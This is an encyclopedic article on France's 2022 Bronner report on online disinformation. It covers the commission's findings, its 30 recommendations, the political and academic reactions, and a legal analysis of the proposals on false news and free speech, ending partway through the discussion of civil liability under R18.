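# The 2022 Bronner report on online disinformation: reception, criticism and follow-up in France

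## What the commission was asked to do and what it proposed

The Bronner report, *Les Lumières à l'ère numérique* ("The Enlightenment in the Digital Age"), is a French report on false and misleading information online. A commission of 14 people, chaired by the sociologist Gérald Bronner, gave it to President Emmanuel Macron on 11 January 2022. It reviews research on why people believe false information, describes who gains from spreading it, and makes 30 recommendations, numbered R1 to R30, to the French state, the European Union, schools, advertisers and online platforms.

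The commission used "false information" as its general term for false or inaccurate content, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. It used "disinformation" only for content created to mislead. The distinction matters legally because the main French offence of publishing false news requires bad faith.

### Macron's letter and the people he appointed

Macron commissioned the report in a letter to Bronner dated 29 September 2021. He wrote that the French used to get their news from a few shared sources, such as television bulletins and printed newspapers, but now got much of it from self-produced content that reached them through ideological affinity or by chance through an algorithm. As examples of the harm, he cited the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol by rioters who believed the American presidential election was fraudulent, and the growth of anti-vaccine movements in France. He expected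 more such harm if France did nothing.

In his letter, Macron asked the commission to survey what researchers know about the internet's effect on citizens and to analyse the threats that reach France through it. He also asked for proposals on education, prevention, regulation and the prosecution of people who spread hate, and for ideas for new shared spaces for democratic life online. The proposals were meant to free society from "filter bubbles", the supposed effect of algorithms that show people mostly what they already agree with. The mandate thus assumed that filter bubbles were a problem, which the commission only partly confirmed.

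Macron asked the Bronner commission to finish its work by January 2022, about three months before the April 2022 presidential election. By its own count, the commission had 100 days, and it decided at the outset not to try to be exhaustive. It drew on published research, earlier reports, hearings and written contributions.

Bronner was a professor at the Université de Paris who had written two books on credulity and the modern market for information, *La Démocratie des crédules* (2013) and *Apocalypse cognitive* (2021). Macron's letter praised him as one of the first to warn of the internet's dangers, so his views were known when he became chairman. The other members included the political scientists Roland Cayrol and Anne Muxel and the historians Jean Garrigues, Iannis Roder and Annette Wieviorka. Laurent Cordonier, a social scientist, directed research at the Fondation Descartes, which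 studies information and public debate. Frédérick Douzet worked on the geopolitics of cyberspace and Bertrand Warusfel on law. Rudy Reichstadt ran Conspiracy Watch, a site on conspiracy theories, while Aude Favre, a journalist, and Rose-Marie Farinella, a teacher, both taught young people to spot fakes. The remaining members were Rahaf Harfoush, an anthropologist of digital culture, and Rachel Khan, a jurist, writer and actress. The surgeon Guy Vallancien had resigned from the commission.

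The members' biographies mention no computer scientist. The commission partly made up for this by questioning Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who made internal company documents public, and staff from Google, Twitter and TikTok at its hearings.

### The diagnosis

The commission's first finding was that false information is a minority of what people see online. Its best French evidence was a Fondation Descartes study, co-authored by Cordonier, that followed the browsing of a representative panel of 2,372 adults for 30 days. In that time, 39% visited an unreliable source at least once, and they spent on average 11% of their daily online news time there, or 0.4% of all their time on the internet. The study mostly tracked visits to websites, so it underestimates what people meet on social networks, a limitation it acknowledged. *Rapport de la « Commission Bronner » sur la désinformation*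 (Cordonier, 2022), which presented the first chapter at a health agency's webinar in May 2022, opened with this "low" exposure, with the adjective in quotation marks.

Even brief exposure to misinformation can have an effect. The Bronner commission relied here on an experiment from September 2020, in which researchers showed five misleading posts about Covid-19 vaccines to 3,000 people in Britain and 3,000 in the United States. The share who said they would definitely take the vaccine fell from 54.1% to 48.6% in Britain and from 42.5% to 39.8% in the United States. Both final figures were about six points below those of control groups who had read five accurate posts. This is good evidence that false posts change stated intentions for a short while, but the experiment did not measure how many people later refused a vaccine.

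The commission attributed belief in false news more to inattention than to partisan wishes. In the studies it cites, people on average believed true news that displeased their political side more readily than false news that flattered it. Those who did well on tests of reflective thinking were better at telling true news from false, and people shared fewer falsehoods after a discreet reminder to think about accuracy. A claim also seems truer the second time people see it, often after they have forgotten where it came from. Feeds that mix news with entertainment and keep showing the same posts make it hard to stay vigilant.

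The second chapter describes three effects of algorithms. Platforms rank what people see by how well it holds their attention. Facebook, for example, at one time gave an "angry" reaction five times the weight of a "like". Platforms also distort people's sense of what others think. In one form of this, which the commission called "popularity bias", an item with many likes gets more exposure and therefore more likes, whatever its quality. A small, motivated group can also gain visibility far out of proportion to its size, as opponents of vaccination did on Facebook before the pandemic.

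The commission did not fully endorse Macron's premise about filter bubbles, however. It reported that some researchers find that social networks enclose people among the like-minded, while others find that users often encounter disagreement there and see more varied sources than they do offline. It called the science unsettled and warned against exaggerating the influence of disinformation on major social events. It wrote that the effect on election results still needed better evidence. Data on France were scarce, and results from the United States might not apply there. These large reservations explain why the first of the report's 30 recommendations is for research.

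The third chapter covers how online advertising funds misinformation. Most online advertising is now "programmatic". Software auctions each space in a fraction of a second, according to who is looking at the page, and the advertiser often has no idea where the advertisement will appear. A cancer research foundation may have helped to fund a site that offered "alternative" cancer treatments in this way. The amount of money involved is much less certain. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, estimated that misinformation earns $2.6 billion a year in advertising worldwide, while the Global Disinformation Index, an American NGO, estimated $235 million for the 20,000 sites in its database. The two estimates differ in date and scope, but an elevenfold gap is still reason for caution. Both organisations also draw up the kind of site lists that the commission went on to recommend to advertisers,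 so they had an interest in the question.

The fourth chapter covers operations by foreign states. Russian operations during the 2016 American election combined hacking, leaks, fake accounts and targeted advertisements. In France, someone published hacked emails from Macron's campaign just before the final round of the 2017 presidential election. The commission stressed how hard it is to prove who is behind an operation. A foreign government may use a domestic activist, and a private operator may act in the hope of winning a government's favour without being its agent. Exposing a campaign can also bring it to the attention of more people.

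France already had a service for this work, Viginum, created in 2021 in response to a Turkish campaign the year before. That campaign used Macron's remarks about the caricatures that the murdered teacher Samuel Paty had shown in class. Viginum detects foreign digital interference, which it defines as coordinated operations by foreign actors who spread plainly misleading and hostile content on platforms to harm the nation's fundamental interests. This definition excludes falsehoods that French citizens spread on their own initiative.

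On the law, the commission thought that France had enough criminal offences. Article 27 of the press law of 29 July 1881 already punishes false news that someone publishes in bad faith and that disturbs, or is liable to disturb, the public peace. What worried the members more was speed, since a court may take months or years over a story that spreads in hours. They therefore looked to two other levers:

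- **Arcom**, the audiovisual and digital regulator, had replaced the older CSA on 1 January 2022, ten days before the handover. Under a law of December 2018 it could send large platforms recommendations on fighting false information and check on their preventive measures. The commission found this power too vague to be effective.
- **The Digital Services Act (DSA)**, an EU regulation on the duties of online platforms, was still under negotiation. A committee of the European Parliament had voted on its version as the commission was finishing its work, and France had just taken over the presidency of the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate.

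The last full chapter deals with education, the subject on which the commission was most confident. Media and information literacy, known in French as EMI, means teaching people how information is produced, selected and spread, including by algorithms. It has been in French education law since 2013, but it is taught across other subjects and has no hours of its own. History teachers and school librarians do most of the teaching, usually in time meant for their own work. The CLEMI, the national centre that trains them, had 19 full-time posts, plus 33 regional coordinators.

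The commission wanted to add critical thinking to EMI. It defined this as the ability to place trust wisely after weighing the quality of the available information, opinions and knowledge, including one's own. The teaching it proposed would partly help pupils notice when their intuitions are likely to mislead them. For example, pupils might learn why the theory of evolution feels wrong as well as what it states, or study the confusion of correlation with cause in both mathematics and history. The commission did not want a new school subject for this. It cited a meta-analysis in which such teaching had a positive effect overall, particularly where pupils discussed realistic problems with one another. It also conceded that courses called critical thinking vary enormously and that researchers rarely check whether the skill lasts or carries over to very different tasks. Its case for education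 was therefore partly political. The members argued that education threatens liberty less than the other remedies and that France can pursue it alone, whereas many other measures depend on the goodwill of American companies.

### The 30 recommendations

The commission set out its proposals by chapter, but sorting them by who would have to act shows more clearly what it was asking for.

| Who would act | Recommendations | Main requests |
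|---|---|---|
| Platforms | R3–R7, R22 | Hide popularity counts by default, watch influencers more closely, give experts more visibility, guard against mass reporting of accounts, consult outside experts on disputed content |
| Advertisers, advertising technology firms, news sites, crowdfunding sites | R8, R9 | Use lists of reliable and unreliable sites, audit campaigns, stop funding disinformation |
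| French government and public bodies | R1, R2, R10–R13, R30 | Fund research, study interface design, share data on foreign interference, coordinate ministries, seek ethical advice on military influence operations and virtual worlds |
| Education authorities, local government, employers, media | R24–R29 | Coordinate and evaluate teaching, train pupils, teachers and adults, make the subject a national cause |
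| French Parliament | R16–R19 | Keep Article 27, widen who can join a prosecution, create a civil remedy, extend Arcom's role |
| EU and OECD | R14, R15, R20, R21, R23 | Prepare for information crises, agree minimum standards, open platform data to researchers, put false news and shared regulation into the DSA |

The commission asked outright for new binding rules in only six of its 30 recommendations: R17, R18 and R19 in French statutes, and R20, R21 and R23 in the DSA. It raised the possibility in three more. In R2 it called for reflection "with a view to" regulating design, and in R8 and R9 it suggested that the state consider certain obligations for companies. In R16 it asked Parliament to leave a law unchanged, and in the other 20 it asked for research, coordination, dialogue, training or good practice.

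Tech Policy Press' *The Bronner Report on Disinformation Hints at Macron's Political Priorities* described many of the recommendations as quite far-reaching if implemented. That seems right for R3, under which platforms would switch off both popularity counts and algorithmic ranking unless a user chose otherwise. These features are central to how platforms make money, but R3 does not name anyone who could compel them to make the change.

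Two parts of Macron's request got little in return. None of the 30 recommendations creates the new democratic spaces he had asked for; the Bronner commission discussed Wikipedia and Taiwan's online consultations in its conclusion and left it there. Nor do the legal proposals deal with hate speech as such, although the letter had spoken of prosecuting those who spread it. They concern false news, and six of them drew most of the later argument:

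- R16 would keep Article 27 as it stands, both as the basis for prosecutions and as the reference definition of false news that a platform may justifiably remove.
- R17 would let associations that fight false news join prosecutions under Article 27 as civil parties.
- R18 would make anyone who knowingly spreads harmful false news online liable for damages, which a court would set partly by the reach of the message and the popularity of its author.
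- R19 would let anyone turn to Arcom when a platform fails to cooperate against the mass spread of false news, and in the fifth chapter, though not in the final list, also to contest a platform's decision about their own content.
- R21 would state in the DSA that platforms' moderation must cover false news liable to disturb public order.
- R22 would set up an independent panel of experts whose opinion platforms could agree to follow when someone asks them to remove alleged false news.

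Before the list, the commission reminded readers that disinformation is mostly legal and that freedom of expression protects it. The members wrote that eradicating it was neither possible nor desirable.

### The handover

Macron received the report on 11 January 2022 and told press associations the same day, "We must also know how to protect ourselves against foreign interference" (Euronews, 2022). Euronews recalled that his 2017 campaign had been hacked and that Moscow had denied any involvement. Bronner said that any measures must be balanced with the need to preserve freedom of expression.

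Euronews summed up the recommendations as teaching children to question what they see on social media, protecting elections better, and punishing people who disturb public order by spreading fake news. The last of these had been an offence under the press law since 1881, though the summary could make it sound new. The commission recommended leaving the wording of the offence unchanged.

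## How politicians, journalists and academics judged the report

The first dispute over the Bronner commission concerned one of its members and began three months before the report was published. Macron had appointed 15 people in September 2021, including the urologist Guy Vallancien. In June 2021 the Ordre des médecins, which disciplines French doctors, had reprimanded Vallancien over a medical certificate that it judged untruthful. The news site The Local, citing L'Express, reported that he had also directed a medical school caught up in the scandal over the neglect of bodies donated for research at Paris-Descartes University. His best-known critic was Irène Frachon, the lung specialist who had helped to reveal the deaths linked to Mediator, a diabetes and weight-loss pill. She wrote in Le Monde that he was a leading figure in a group of senior doctors who had tried to discredit, play down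 or even deny the harm the drug did.

Bronner at first stood by Vallancien, saying on television that he had looked for competence and diversity. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Complotisme et fake news le Pr Vallancien maintenu dans la commission Bronner* (2021) reported that the commission heard Vallancien at length at its first working session and decided to keep him. He resigned three days later. In remarks quoted in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Guy Vallancien démissionne de la commission Bronner*, he denounced a shameful smear campaign. He said he could have stayed, but that this would have meant conflict within the commission, and he denied any responsibility for what happened at Paris-Descartes. The quoted remarks did not separately address Mediator or the certificate.

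Frachon's concern went beyond Vallancien's record. She feared that a commission with a compromised member would deepen the divide between many citizens and the elites they criticise, "wrongly or sometimes rightly". Vallancien left before the commission had done much work, so the affair is not evidence of the report's quality. But it gave opponents an argument about trust, which one of them was still using a year later.

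### The National Assembly hearing

On 2 November 2022 the National Assembly's committee on culture and education questioned Bronner for an hour and a half. According to the official record, the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Gérald Bronner* (2022), the most favourable speakers came from the three groups that supported Macron. Fabienne Colboc, of the president's party Renaissance, said the report was in line with the platform laws her side had passed in the previous term. Géraldine Bannier, of the centrist MoDem, said making critical thinking a national cause was an excellent idea. Jérémie Patrier-Leitus, of the centre-right Horizons, found the report essential and gripping, and took from it the warning that some citizens were in a kind of mental secession from the rest.

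Colboc also asked how the platforms had received the proposals and whether anyone could act on them. Bronner replied that the companies had too much political power and no legitimacy to hold it, but that states had to negotiate with them. He was fairly optimistic, mainly because the platforms had promised researchers access to data. He thought France could bargain effectively only through the European Union.

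The Socialist Claudia Rouaux judged the recommendations clear, precise and concrete, but thought the commission had paid little attention to public broadcasting, which had been weakened by state cuts and a recent change in its funding. Bronner agreed that a public news service was very important. He added that public broadcasters should stay out of the competition for attention, and he thought they were not really doing so.

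Deputies from Les Républicains, the main party of the traditional right, were more sceptical but not hostile. Isabelle Périgault wondered whether it was enough to blame social networks for the loss of common ground, since people had built them and chosen to use them. When she asked why training in critical thinking should go beyond schools, Bronner answered that older people share the most false information. Alexandre Portier pointed out that the 2023 budget bill contained nothing for the research that the commission had listed first. Bronner said that France lacked research posts in the field and that academic careers often penalised the interdisciplinary work it required.

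Deputies from La France insoumise, the Greens and the Communists attended the hearing, but none of them spoke, so it shows little about what left-wing parties other than the Socialists thought.

Caroline Parmentier of the Rassemblement National (RN), the far-right party long led by Marine Le Pen, attacked Bronner. She recalled an April 2021 interview in which, by her account, he had said that conspiracy theorists were over-represented in her party and that a mental disorder reinforced their reasoning. She also brought up Vallancien's resignation. She accused Bronner of contempt for people who had worried about vaccine side effects, when the government itself had suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine. She asked who decides what counts as a conspiracy and who counts as a conspiracy theorist, and answered, "You." She suggested that the term was a convenient way to discredit and censor people, and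 that it let Bronner's camp claim reason for itself.

Parmentier also cited a Le Monde article of 9 January 2022, which she said raised conflicts of interest and faults of method. Her example was Bronner's theory of "available brain time", from his book *Apocalypse cognitive*, that people have far more free attention than their ancestors did. The article appeared two days before Macron received the report. As she described it, it criticised the chairman and his earlier work rather than the published report. Bronner did not address the point about conflicts of interest.

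On the question of who decides, Bronner said there was a misunderstanding. He said he assessed the quality of the argument offered as proof of a plot, not whether the plot was real, and that he had no wish to create a ministry of truth. This is a good answer for teaching. A teacher can show that an argument confuses correlation with cause without ruling on the plot itself, and a reasonable worry about one vaccine's side effects would pass the same test. But the answer does not cover the commission's legal proposals. Courts, and under R22 a panel of experts, would have to decide whether a piece of news was false. Stéphane Lenormand, from the small centrist group LIOT, had asked how such a panel might affect freedom of expression, and Bronner did not return to the question in his replies at the hearing.

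He then went further, telling Parmentier that the RN comes first in all the surveys on the politics of people who share false information, "and I am sorry about it". He named none of these surveys. Earlier in the session he had claimed, also without a source, that the far right spreads more false information than other political families in every country, and that the same is slightly true of the far left. This broader claim, if correct, would make his statement about the RN plausible, but it would not establish that every French survey agrees. His statement also does not answer Parmentier's objection, because the average behaviour of a party's supporters does not determine who should apply the label "conspiracy theorist", or by what rule.

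Her party was also divided. Angélique Ranc, another RN deputy, called the recommendations on algorithms necessary and asked how France could stop social networks from controlling information. Sophie Blanc, also of the RN, asked who would objectively teach children to doubt and analyse. Annie Genevard of Les Républicains, a former teacher, shared this concern and asked how anyone could guarantee that media education would be perfectly neutral, especially towards minority opinions.

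Bronner replied that learning to recognise when one's intuitions mislead is politically neutral, whatever the teacher's opinions, and that bias was if anything less likely there than in other lessons. This is persuasive for exercises in probability or causation. But Genevard had asked about media education, which Bronner had just told the committee was different from critical thinking. He conceded that teachers' neutrality was a real question, but dismissed it as irrelevant to critical thinking. He did not answer it for lessons on which newspapers and websites to trust, where a teacher's preferences could matter most.

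### Bias and political motive

The European Conservative, a right-wing English-language magazine, made the most sweeping accusation of bias. It read the title *Les Lumières à l'ère numérique* as a political programme that cast Macron's opponents as enemies of the Enlightenment. It said that the commission's members shared one outlook from the start, that sociologists and political scientists from left-leaning university departments predominated, and that the commission lumped together populists, Trump supporters, climate sceptics and opponents of vaccination. It also complained that the commission blamed only the far right and ignored Islamist hatred and platforms' role in recruiting jihadists.

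The report's text contradicts some of these criticisms. Its fourth chapter does discuss jihadist propaganda, although that chapter is about foreign interference and does not fully answer the complaint about how platforms help recruiters. The magazine also wrote that the commission treated the danger of false information as beyond question, but the first two chapters report low average exposure and describe the science on filter bubbles as unsettled. Only four of the commission's 14 members were sociologists or political scientists in the ordinary sense: Bronner, Cordonier, Cayrol and Muxel.

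The complaint about a shared outlook is stronger. Walzer (2022), in *Le retour « rationaliste » de la sociologie des croyances collectives*, a study of Bronner's sociology based on interviews with him, mentions that Cordonier had worked with Bronner since a postdoctoral post in 2017 and that Aude Favre started her YouTube channel after admiring *La Démocratie des crédules*. No member of the commission was known as a critic of Bronner's approach. The reservations in the report suggest that the commission often weighed evidence fairly, but it was unlikely to question whether reasoning errors were the right place to start.

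Bronner told L'Express in 2021 that he had the impression Macron had created the commission because the president was especially watchful about the anti-vaccine movement. The presidential election was then months away. Bronner also described himself to Walzer as a man of the progressive left, very hostile to political extremes. This context makes Parmentier's suspicion easier to understand, but it does not show that the commission wrote for Macron's campaign, and none of its 30 recommendations singles out a party.

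Historians and lawyers found the appeal to the Enlightenment awkward for another reason. The historian Antoine Lilti observed in a Collège de France interview, *Tout l’effort des Lumières consiste à penser les contradictions et les ambivalences* (2022), that people who denounce plots also claim the Enlightenment ideal of free criticism of established truths. They push it to extremes, sometimes to absurdity, while Enlightenment thinkers wanted to preserve certain authorities, especially scholarly ones. People in the eighteenth century already disagreed about how far criticism should go and what to do about those who used a free press to spread false news. Rachel Griffin, then a doctoral candidate at the Sciences Po law school, noted in Tech Policy Press that the report opens with Kant's call to dare to know, then spends over a hundred pages on the dangers of people who refuse to take experts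 at their word. Bronner partly accepted the difficulty, telling the deputies that Enlightenment thinkers had perhaps been too optimistic in expecting the most rational ideas to win in a free market.

### The charge of "solutionism"

Griffin's main objection to the diagnosis was that it treated the internet in isolation from society. The commission notes in its introduction that disinformation and conspiracy theories thrive where life is precarious, for example in areas of high unemployment, but according to Griffin it never returns to the point. She called the approach "solutionist", a term the writer Evgeny Morozov used for the belief that technology can fix social problems without addressing their causes. The policy scholar Ben Green had extended the idea to technology regulation, where consultations and codes of conduct can be easy substitutes for difficult political choices.

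She gave hate speech as an example. Research suggests that politicians' hostile rhetoric encourages hate speech among citizens, and she pointed to the language French ministers and candidates were using about Islam during the election campaign. A policy confined to platforms would not address that source. Bronner later unintentionally gave her argument some support when he told the deputies that the commission had not dealt with online hate and that he was not competent on the subject.

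The European Conservative reached a similar conclusion from the opposite political side. It argued that the commission had cause and effect backwards, because conspiracy theories grow where politicians lie and where democracies tolerate too little disagreement. It said governments had destroyed trust, for example through the authorities' contradictory statements during the pandemic. Frachon's warning about elites made a similar point. These critics disagree about nearly everything else, but they all thought distrust had causes beyond individual psychology and digital technology.

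The list of recommendations supports the critics on this point. It contains measures for platforms, advertisers, schools, courts and researchers, but nothing on unemployment or the truthfulness of official communication. The commission's mandate partly excuses this, since Macron had asked about the internet and had given it little time. But he had also asked about prevention, and the commission could be expected to explain why it raised a social cause in its introduction and then did not address it.

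Griffin also wrote that many recommendations amount to setting up a new expert body and leaving it to work out what to do. That is a fair description of several, including the proposed interministerial unit on critical thinking and OECD committee on disinformation. She also said that the commission treated media literacy as a silver bullet and hardly explained how it would work. This was too severe, because the education chapter gives examples of lessons and admits the gaps in the evidence. Her stronger point was that people share stories because they are angry or afraid as well as because they are mistaken. The commission knew that platforms reward anger, yet the remedy it trusted most is aimed at inattention. A lesson on correlation may not stop someone who shares a false story out of dislike for a minister.

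### The dispute over Bronner's sociology

Griffin wrote about the report itself, but much of the academic criticism associated with it was written about Bronner's earlier books. Only part of that criticism also applies to the report.

*Le biais Bronner ou la reductio ad cerebrum* (Boullier, 2021), published some months before the commission existed, is a polemic against Bronner's *Apocalypse cognitive*. Dominique Boullier, a sociologist at Sciences Po, accused Bronner of reducing society to individuals, individuals to brains, and brains to features that have not changed since the first humans. He argued that if such fixed features explain what people click on, nobody in particular is responsible. Bronner described screens as burgling our attention, and Boullier called this a burglary without burglars. He also questioned the calculation behind "available brain time", which starts around 1800,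 when industrial working hours were long. He argued that starting in the Middle Ages, which had many religious holidays, would give a very different curve.

Boullier's most precise objection concerned a 2018 study in *Science*, in which Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues found that false news spread faster than true news on Twitter. Bronner concluded that credulity has a competitive advantage in a deregulated market for information. Boullier replied that the researchers had attributed the difference to novelty, since people pass on what surprises them. If surprise drives the spread, slowing down what platforms amplify may do more to limit false news than teaching people to be less gullible.

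The commission named Facebook and the advertising trade and asked platforms to change their design, so Boullier's charge that Bronner names no culprits and offers no remedy does not apply to the report. His objection to the emphasis on individual reasoning does apply, and Griffin made the same objection.

Nicolas Walzer's article is milder. He reproached Boullier for ignoring Bronner's cautions about brain science, and Bronner told him that he was wary of importing its results naively into sociology. Walzer was concerned that Bronner's roles as sociologist, campaigner for rationalism, expert and media figure had become hard to tell apart since about 2015. Many sociologists of religion suspend judgement on whether the beliefs they study are true, but Bronner thinks this loses part of the explanation. He gave the example of people who dance for rain in the rainy season, when rain often follows.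 A researcher who refuses to rule out the dance as the cause, he said, cannot explain why the belief persists. That position is reasonable for research on testable claims, and a commission on false information could hardly have worked without it. Walzer mentions the commission only in passing, to note that some conspiracy theorists now call Bronner "Macron's Minister of Truth".

Ysé Vauchez's doctoral thesis in political science, defended in 2024 at the Université Paris 1, treats the commission mainly as an event in Bronner's career. A review for CORTECS (2026), a French group that trains people in critical thinking, sets out her argument. She studied the loose network of journalists, academics, teachers and activists who fight fake news, drawing on 51 interviews, observation in schools and a sample of 141 television and radio programmes. In 77% of the programmes, nobody openly acknowledged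 that the meaning of "fake news" was disputed. She described Bronner as the network's ideal intermediary between research, the media and the state. According to the reviewer, media visibility made him the obvious expert for officials, their appointments then confirmed his authority, and the state's recognition of him peaked with the handover of the report in January 2022.

This explains how one approach to false information came to dominate French policy, but does not show that the approach is wrong. The reviewer also remarked that Vauchez draws authority from a similar circle, through her institution and distinguished jury. Her observations in schools bear more directly on the commission's proposals. She found that media education tended to reward pupils who rejected sources already marked as disreputable, and that teachers expected different critical abilities from pupils of different social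 backgrounds. Genevard had feared political bias among teachers, whereas Vauchez's evidence points to class bias, in the kind of lesson that Bronner's answer had not covered.

Vauchez also called the alarm of 2016 to 2018 a moral panic, meaning a collective reaction out of proportion to the threat. The CORTECS reviewer objected that she never says what a proportionate reaction would have been. Her sample of programmes also ends in May 2019, before the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol, so it cannot show whether the alarm of 2022 was excessive. Grégoire Darcy makes a different complaint in *Lutter contre la désinformation* (2025), a policy brief from the Institut Jean Nicod, a cognitive science laboratory in Paris. He argues that current policy handles disinformation badly because it reacts to crises with fact-checking, debunking and communication. This criticism applies less to the Bronner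 commission than to most, because the commission put its greatest confidence in teaching people before they meet a falsehood.

The best evidence for those who think the threat is overstated is the commission's own finding that the French panel had little exposure to unreliable sources. Bronner sounded more alarmed when he spoke to the deputies. He cited a later NewsGuard survey that put the rate of false information at around 20% on networks popular with young people, and called the figure gigantic. The two findings are compatible, since the panel study measured people's time online and NewsGuard measured content on particular networks. Bronner also supported the commission's point about small, motivated groups by saying that recent studies show 1% of social media users publish a third of the content.

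## Did the legal proposals threaten free speech?

Critics attacked R16 at length, although it would not have changed French law. R17, R18, R21 and R22 would have changed who could bring a case, what people could sue over and what platforms took down. How far each one threatened free speech depends mostly on which of Article 27's conditions it kept.

### R16: keeping Article 27

Article 27 carries a fine of €45,000 and no prison term. As the Bronner commission read the case law, a court can convict only if it finds all of the following:

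- The author announced news, meaning a recent event that the audience did not yet know about. Comment on information that is already public does not count.
- The news was false in its facts or circumstances.
- The author made it public, by whatever means, in bad faith.
- It disturbed the public peace or was liable to do so. The commission included street disorder, tension between citizens and effects on international relations, and noted that the prosecution need not prove that any disorder occurred.

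The Ministère de la Justice's *L’appréhension judiciaire de la lutte contre les manipulations de l’information* (2026), a legal note on the offences available against false information, includes two convictions that show the kind of falsehood courts have punished. In a case that reached France's highest court in 1963, a newspaper had printed an invented story that bombers were flying missions in the Algerian war from a French base in Morocco. In 2000, a court in Nanterre convicted a journalist who had hired extras to stage an attack on police officers. Viewers could recognise the town, and the town hall had to respond urgently to calm people.

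The ministry added that falsity alone does not prove bad faith, though a court may infer it when the story was implausible to the person who spread it. It also said that the offence appears broad and that the European Convention on Human Rights calls for restraint in using it. It gave the example of *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Ukraine had acted disproportionately by convicting a man for handing out eight copies of a fake newspaper that announced the president's death during an election campaign. The Court reasoned that there were few copies, that the man had not written them, and that the Convention protects people who pass on information even when there are strong doubts that it is true.

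Rachel Griffin also relied on human rights law when she criticised R16 in Tech Policy Press. She argued that freedom of expression unambiguously includes the right to make false statements. A state may limit that right for a legitimate purpose, but human rights law generally rejects bans that are broad and vague or that are not justified by a clear social harm. She thought Article 27 failed this test. Because a statement need only be capable of disturbing public order, she feared that the offence could cover a great deal of legitimate journalism and commentary.

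The commission accepted Griffin's starting point. It wrote that spreading news that turns out to be false is not in itself wrongful in a liberal system, and that punishing every false story would breach both the Constitution and France's international commitments. They disagree about whether Article 27 is narrow enough. Griffin's fear about commentary seems overstated, because the courts exclude comment on known facts and an honest mistake is not bad faith. She gave no example of a French court using the article against legitimate journalism. But she was right about the public peace. A false story on almost any heated subject could cause tension between citizens, and an effect on international relations is very different from a riot. In practice, the bad-faith condition is the main protection for journalists.

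R16 would also have kept a part of Article 27 that the commission did not quote. The political scientist Géraldine Muhlmann pointed out in *Les nouveaux défis médiatiques* (2018) that this part punishes bad-faith publication liable to undermine the discipline or morale of the armed forces or to hinder the war effort. Neither Griffin nor The European Conservative raised this, although it seems a more direct threat to political speech than the article's first paragraph.

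The European Conservative focused on risk, quoting the commission's remark that nobody need prove an actual disturbance and warning of an era in which the law would punish the intention to commit a crime like the crime itself. But the remark described existing law, and Article 27 does not punish intentions alone, since the author must have published something. Still, a court judging a risk rather than an actual disturbance must guess how people would have reacted, which also worried Griffin.

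The magazine also misread the report, writing that it acknowledges a "very slim" legal basis for defining bad faith. The commission was describing all the conditions of Article 27 together when it called its legal basis "restreinte mais solide" (narrow but solid), and it saw the narrowness as a virtue. The magazine's claim that bad faith is hard to prove is better founded.

Griffin's remaining objection to R16 was that the commission called criminal penalties an essential instrument against disinformation without offering evidence that they had ever had a good effect. This is correct, as the commission used past cases to define the offence but did not examine whether convictions deter anyone. It also hoped that R17 would increase the use of Article 27, which suggests that prosecutors rarely invoke it. According to a bill in the Sénat, the politician Jules Simon had already called Article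 27 superfluous in the debates before the 1881 vote, because the public was becoming better informed and had many newspapers to choose from.

The commission's best argument for R16 is that the likely alternatives were worse. It feared that a new offence would clutter the law and might conflict with freedom of expression, whereas judges had already settled what the existing one meant. R16 was also more restrained than amendments that some deputies proposed in 2018, when Parliament was debating a law on false information in elections. *Amendement n° CL31* (Kuster and Le Grip, 2018) would have raised the Article 27 fine to €75,000, but the Assembly's committee rejected it. *Amendement n° 157* (Huyghe, Abad and colleagues) would have added a year in prison, but nobody moved it.

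### R17: letting associations act

A civil party in a French criminal case can claim damages and can generally start proceedings even if the prosecutor has not. The commission hoped that giving associations this right in Article 27 cases would lead to more prosecutions, a stronger deterrent and more detailed case law on social networks.

R17 would have made trials more likely without making any new kind of statement unlawful, and a trial is costly even for someone who is acquitted. French press law already lets certain associations take legal action over discriminatory insults, defamation and incitement. Muhlmann argued, four years before the report, that this had encouraged groups to compete over their injuries and memories, and that the associations were also engaged in politics in the broad sense. The same could happen with false news, because an association would choose which falsehoods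 to pursue. In discrimination cases, the people directly concerned can object to an association's action, but a false story that threatens the public peace often doesn't directly concern anyone who could object. The commission did not discuss selective prosecution.

*France debates making fake news a crime*, an article from the Spanish news service Aceprensa, said these groups would need accreditation under European rules such as the DSA. R17 contains no such condition.

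### R18: damages for harmful false news

The commission went further in R18, which it drafted as a new article for the 2004 law on the digital economy. It had noticed that no specific French rule covers false news that harms only private individuals, who generally have to sue for defamation, which requires an attack on their honour or reputation. Liability under the new article would extend to anyone who knowingly passed the false news on.

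A baker's former employee might post publicly that the bakery has closed for good, knowing that it is open. The post announces a new and false fact in bad faith, but Article 27 does not apply because a closed bakery does not threaten the public peace. Defamation law would not help the baker much either, because closing a shop is not dishonourable. Under R18 the baker would need to show only that the former employee knew the news was inaccurate and that it did some harm, such as a day of lost sales. A neighbour who believed the post and shared it would owe no damages.

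This seems a fair result for the baker, and the commission presented dropping the public-order condition as an advantage. But R18 would also allow a company or a minister to sue, and its text has no exception for journalism or subjects of public interest. A company could sue a trade unionist who announced that a factory was about to close, alleging that the unionist knew this was false. The company would lose if it could not prove that knowledge, but the unionist would still need a lawyer.

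R18 might also have exposed people to claims years after a post, a problem the critics did not mention. Press offences usually have a time limit of three months, but the commission placed R18 outside the press law and did not say which limit would apply. Privacy cases also fall outside the press law, under the civil code, and Muhlmann noted that their limit is five years and that the financial penalties are sometimes heavier.

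The method for setting damages is also odd. A court would consider the economic loss, the moral harm, how far and how fast the news spread, and separately the author's audience and online popularity. The news's reach already reflects how much a large following contributed to the harm, so counting popularity separately would make a well-known author pay more than an unknown one for the same damage. That looks more like punishment than compensation, and the commission called the measure a civil "sanction".

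That word may have contributed to a mistake by Aceprensa, which reported that the commission wanted to classify spreading false information as "a new form of crime", with possible criminal sanctions that would depend on the damage, the audience and the author's popularity. These are R18's criteria for civil damages, and R18 would not have created a crime or a fine.

Griffin correctly described R18 as civil liability, but said that it would cover almost all false information. That is too strong, because the claimant must prove both knowledge and harm. Her argument about platforms is better. She expected them to become liable once notified of a post, and therefore to censor widely. R18 does not mention platforms, but under the 2004 law, as Muhlmann explained it, a host can be liable if it knows of illegal content and does not act promptly. R18 would have made more content illegal. A platform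 that received a complaint from the baker could not easily find out what the former employee knew, so removing the post would be the simplest response. Griffin went too far only in calling this censorship "proactive", because the 2004 law did not oblige hosts to monitor their networks and the pressure would have come mainly after a complaint.

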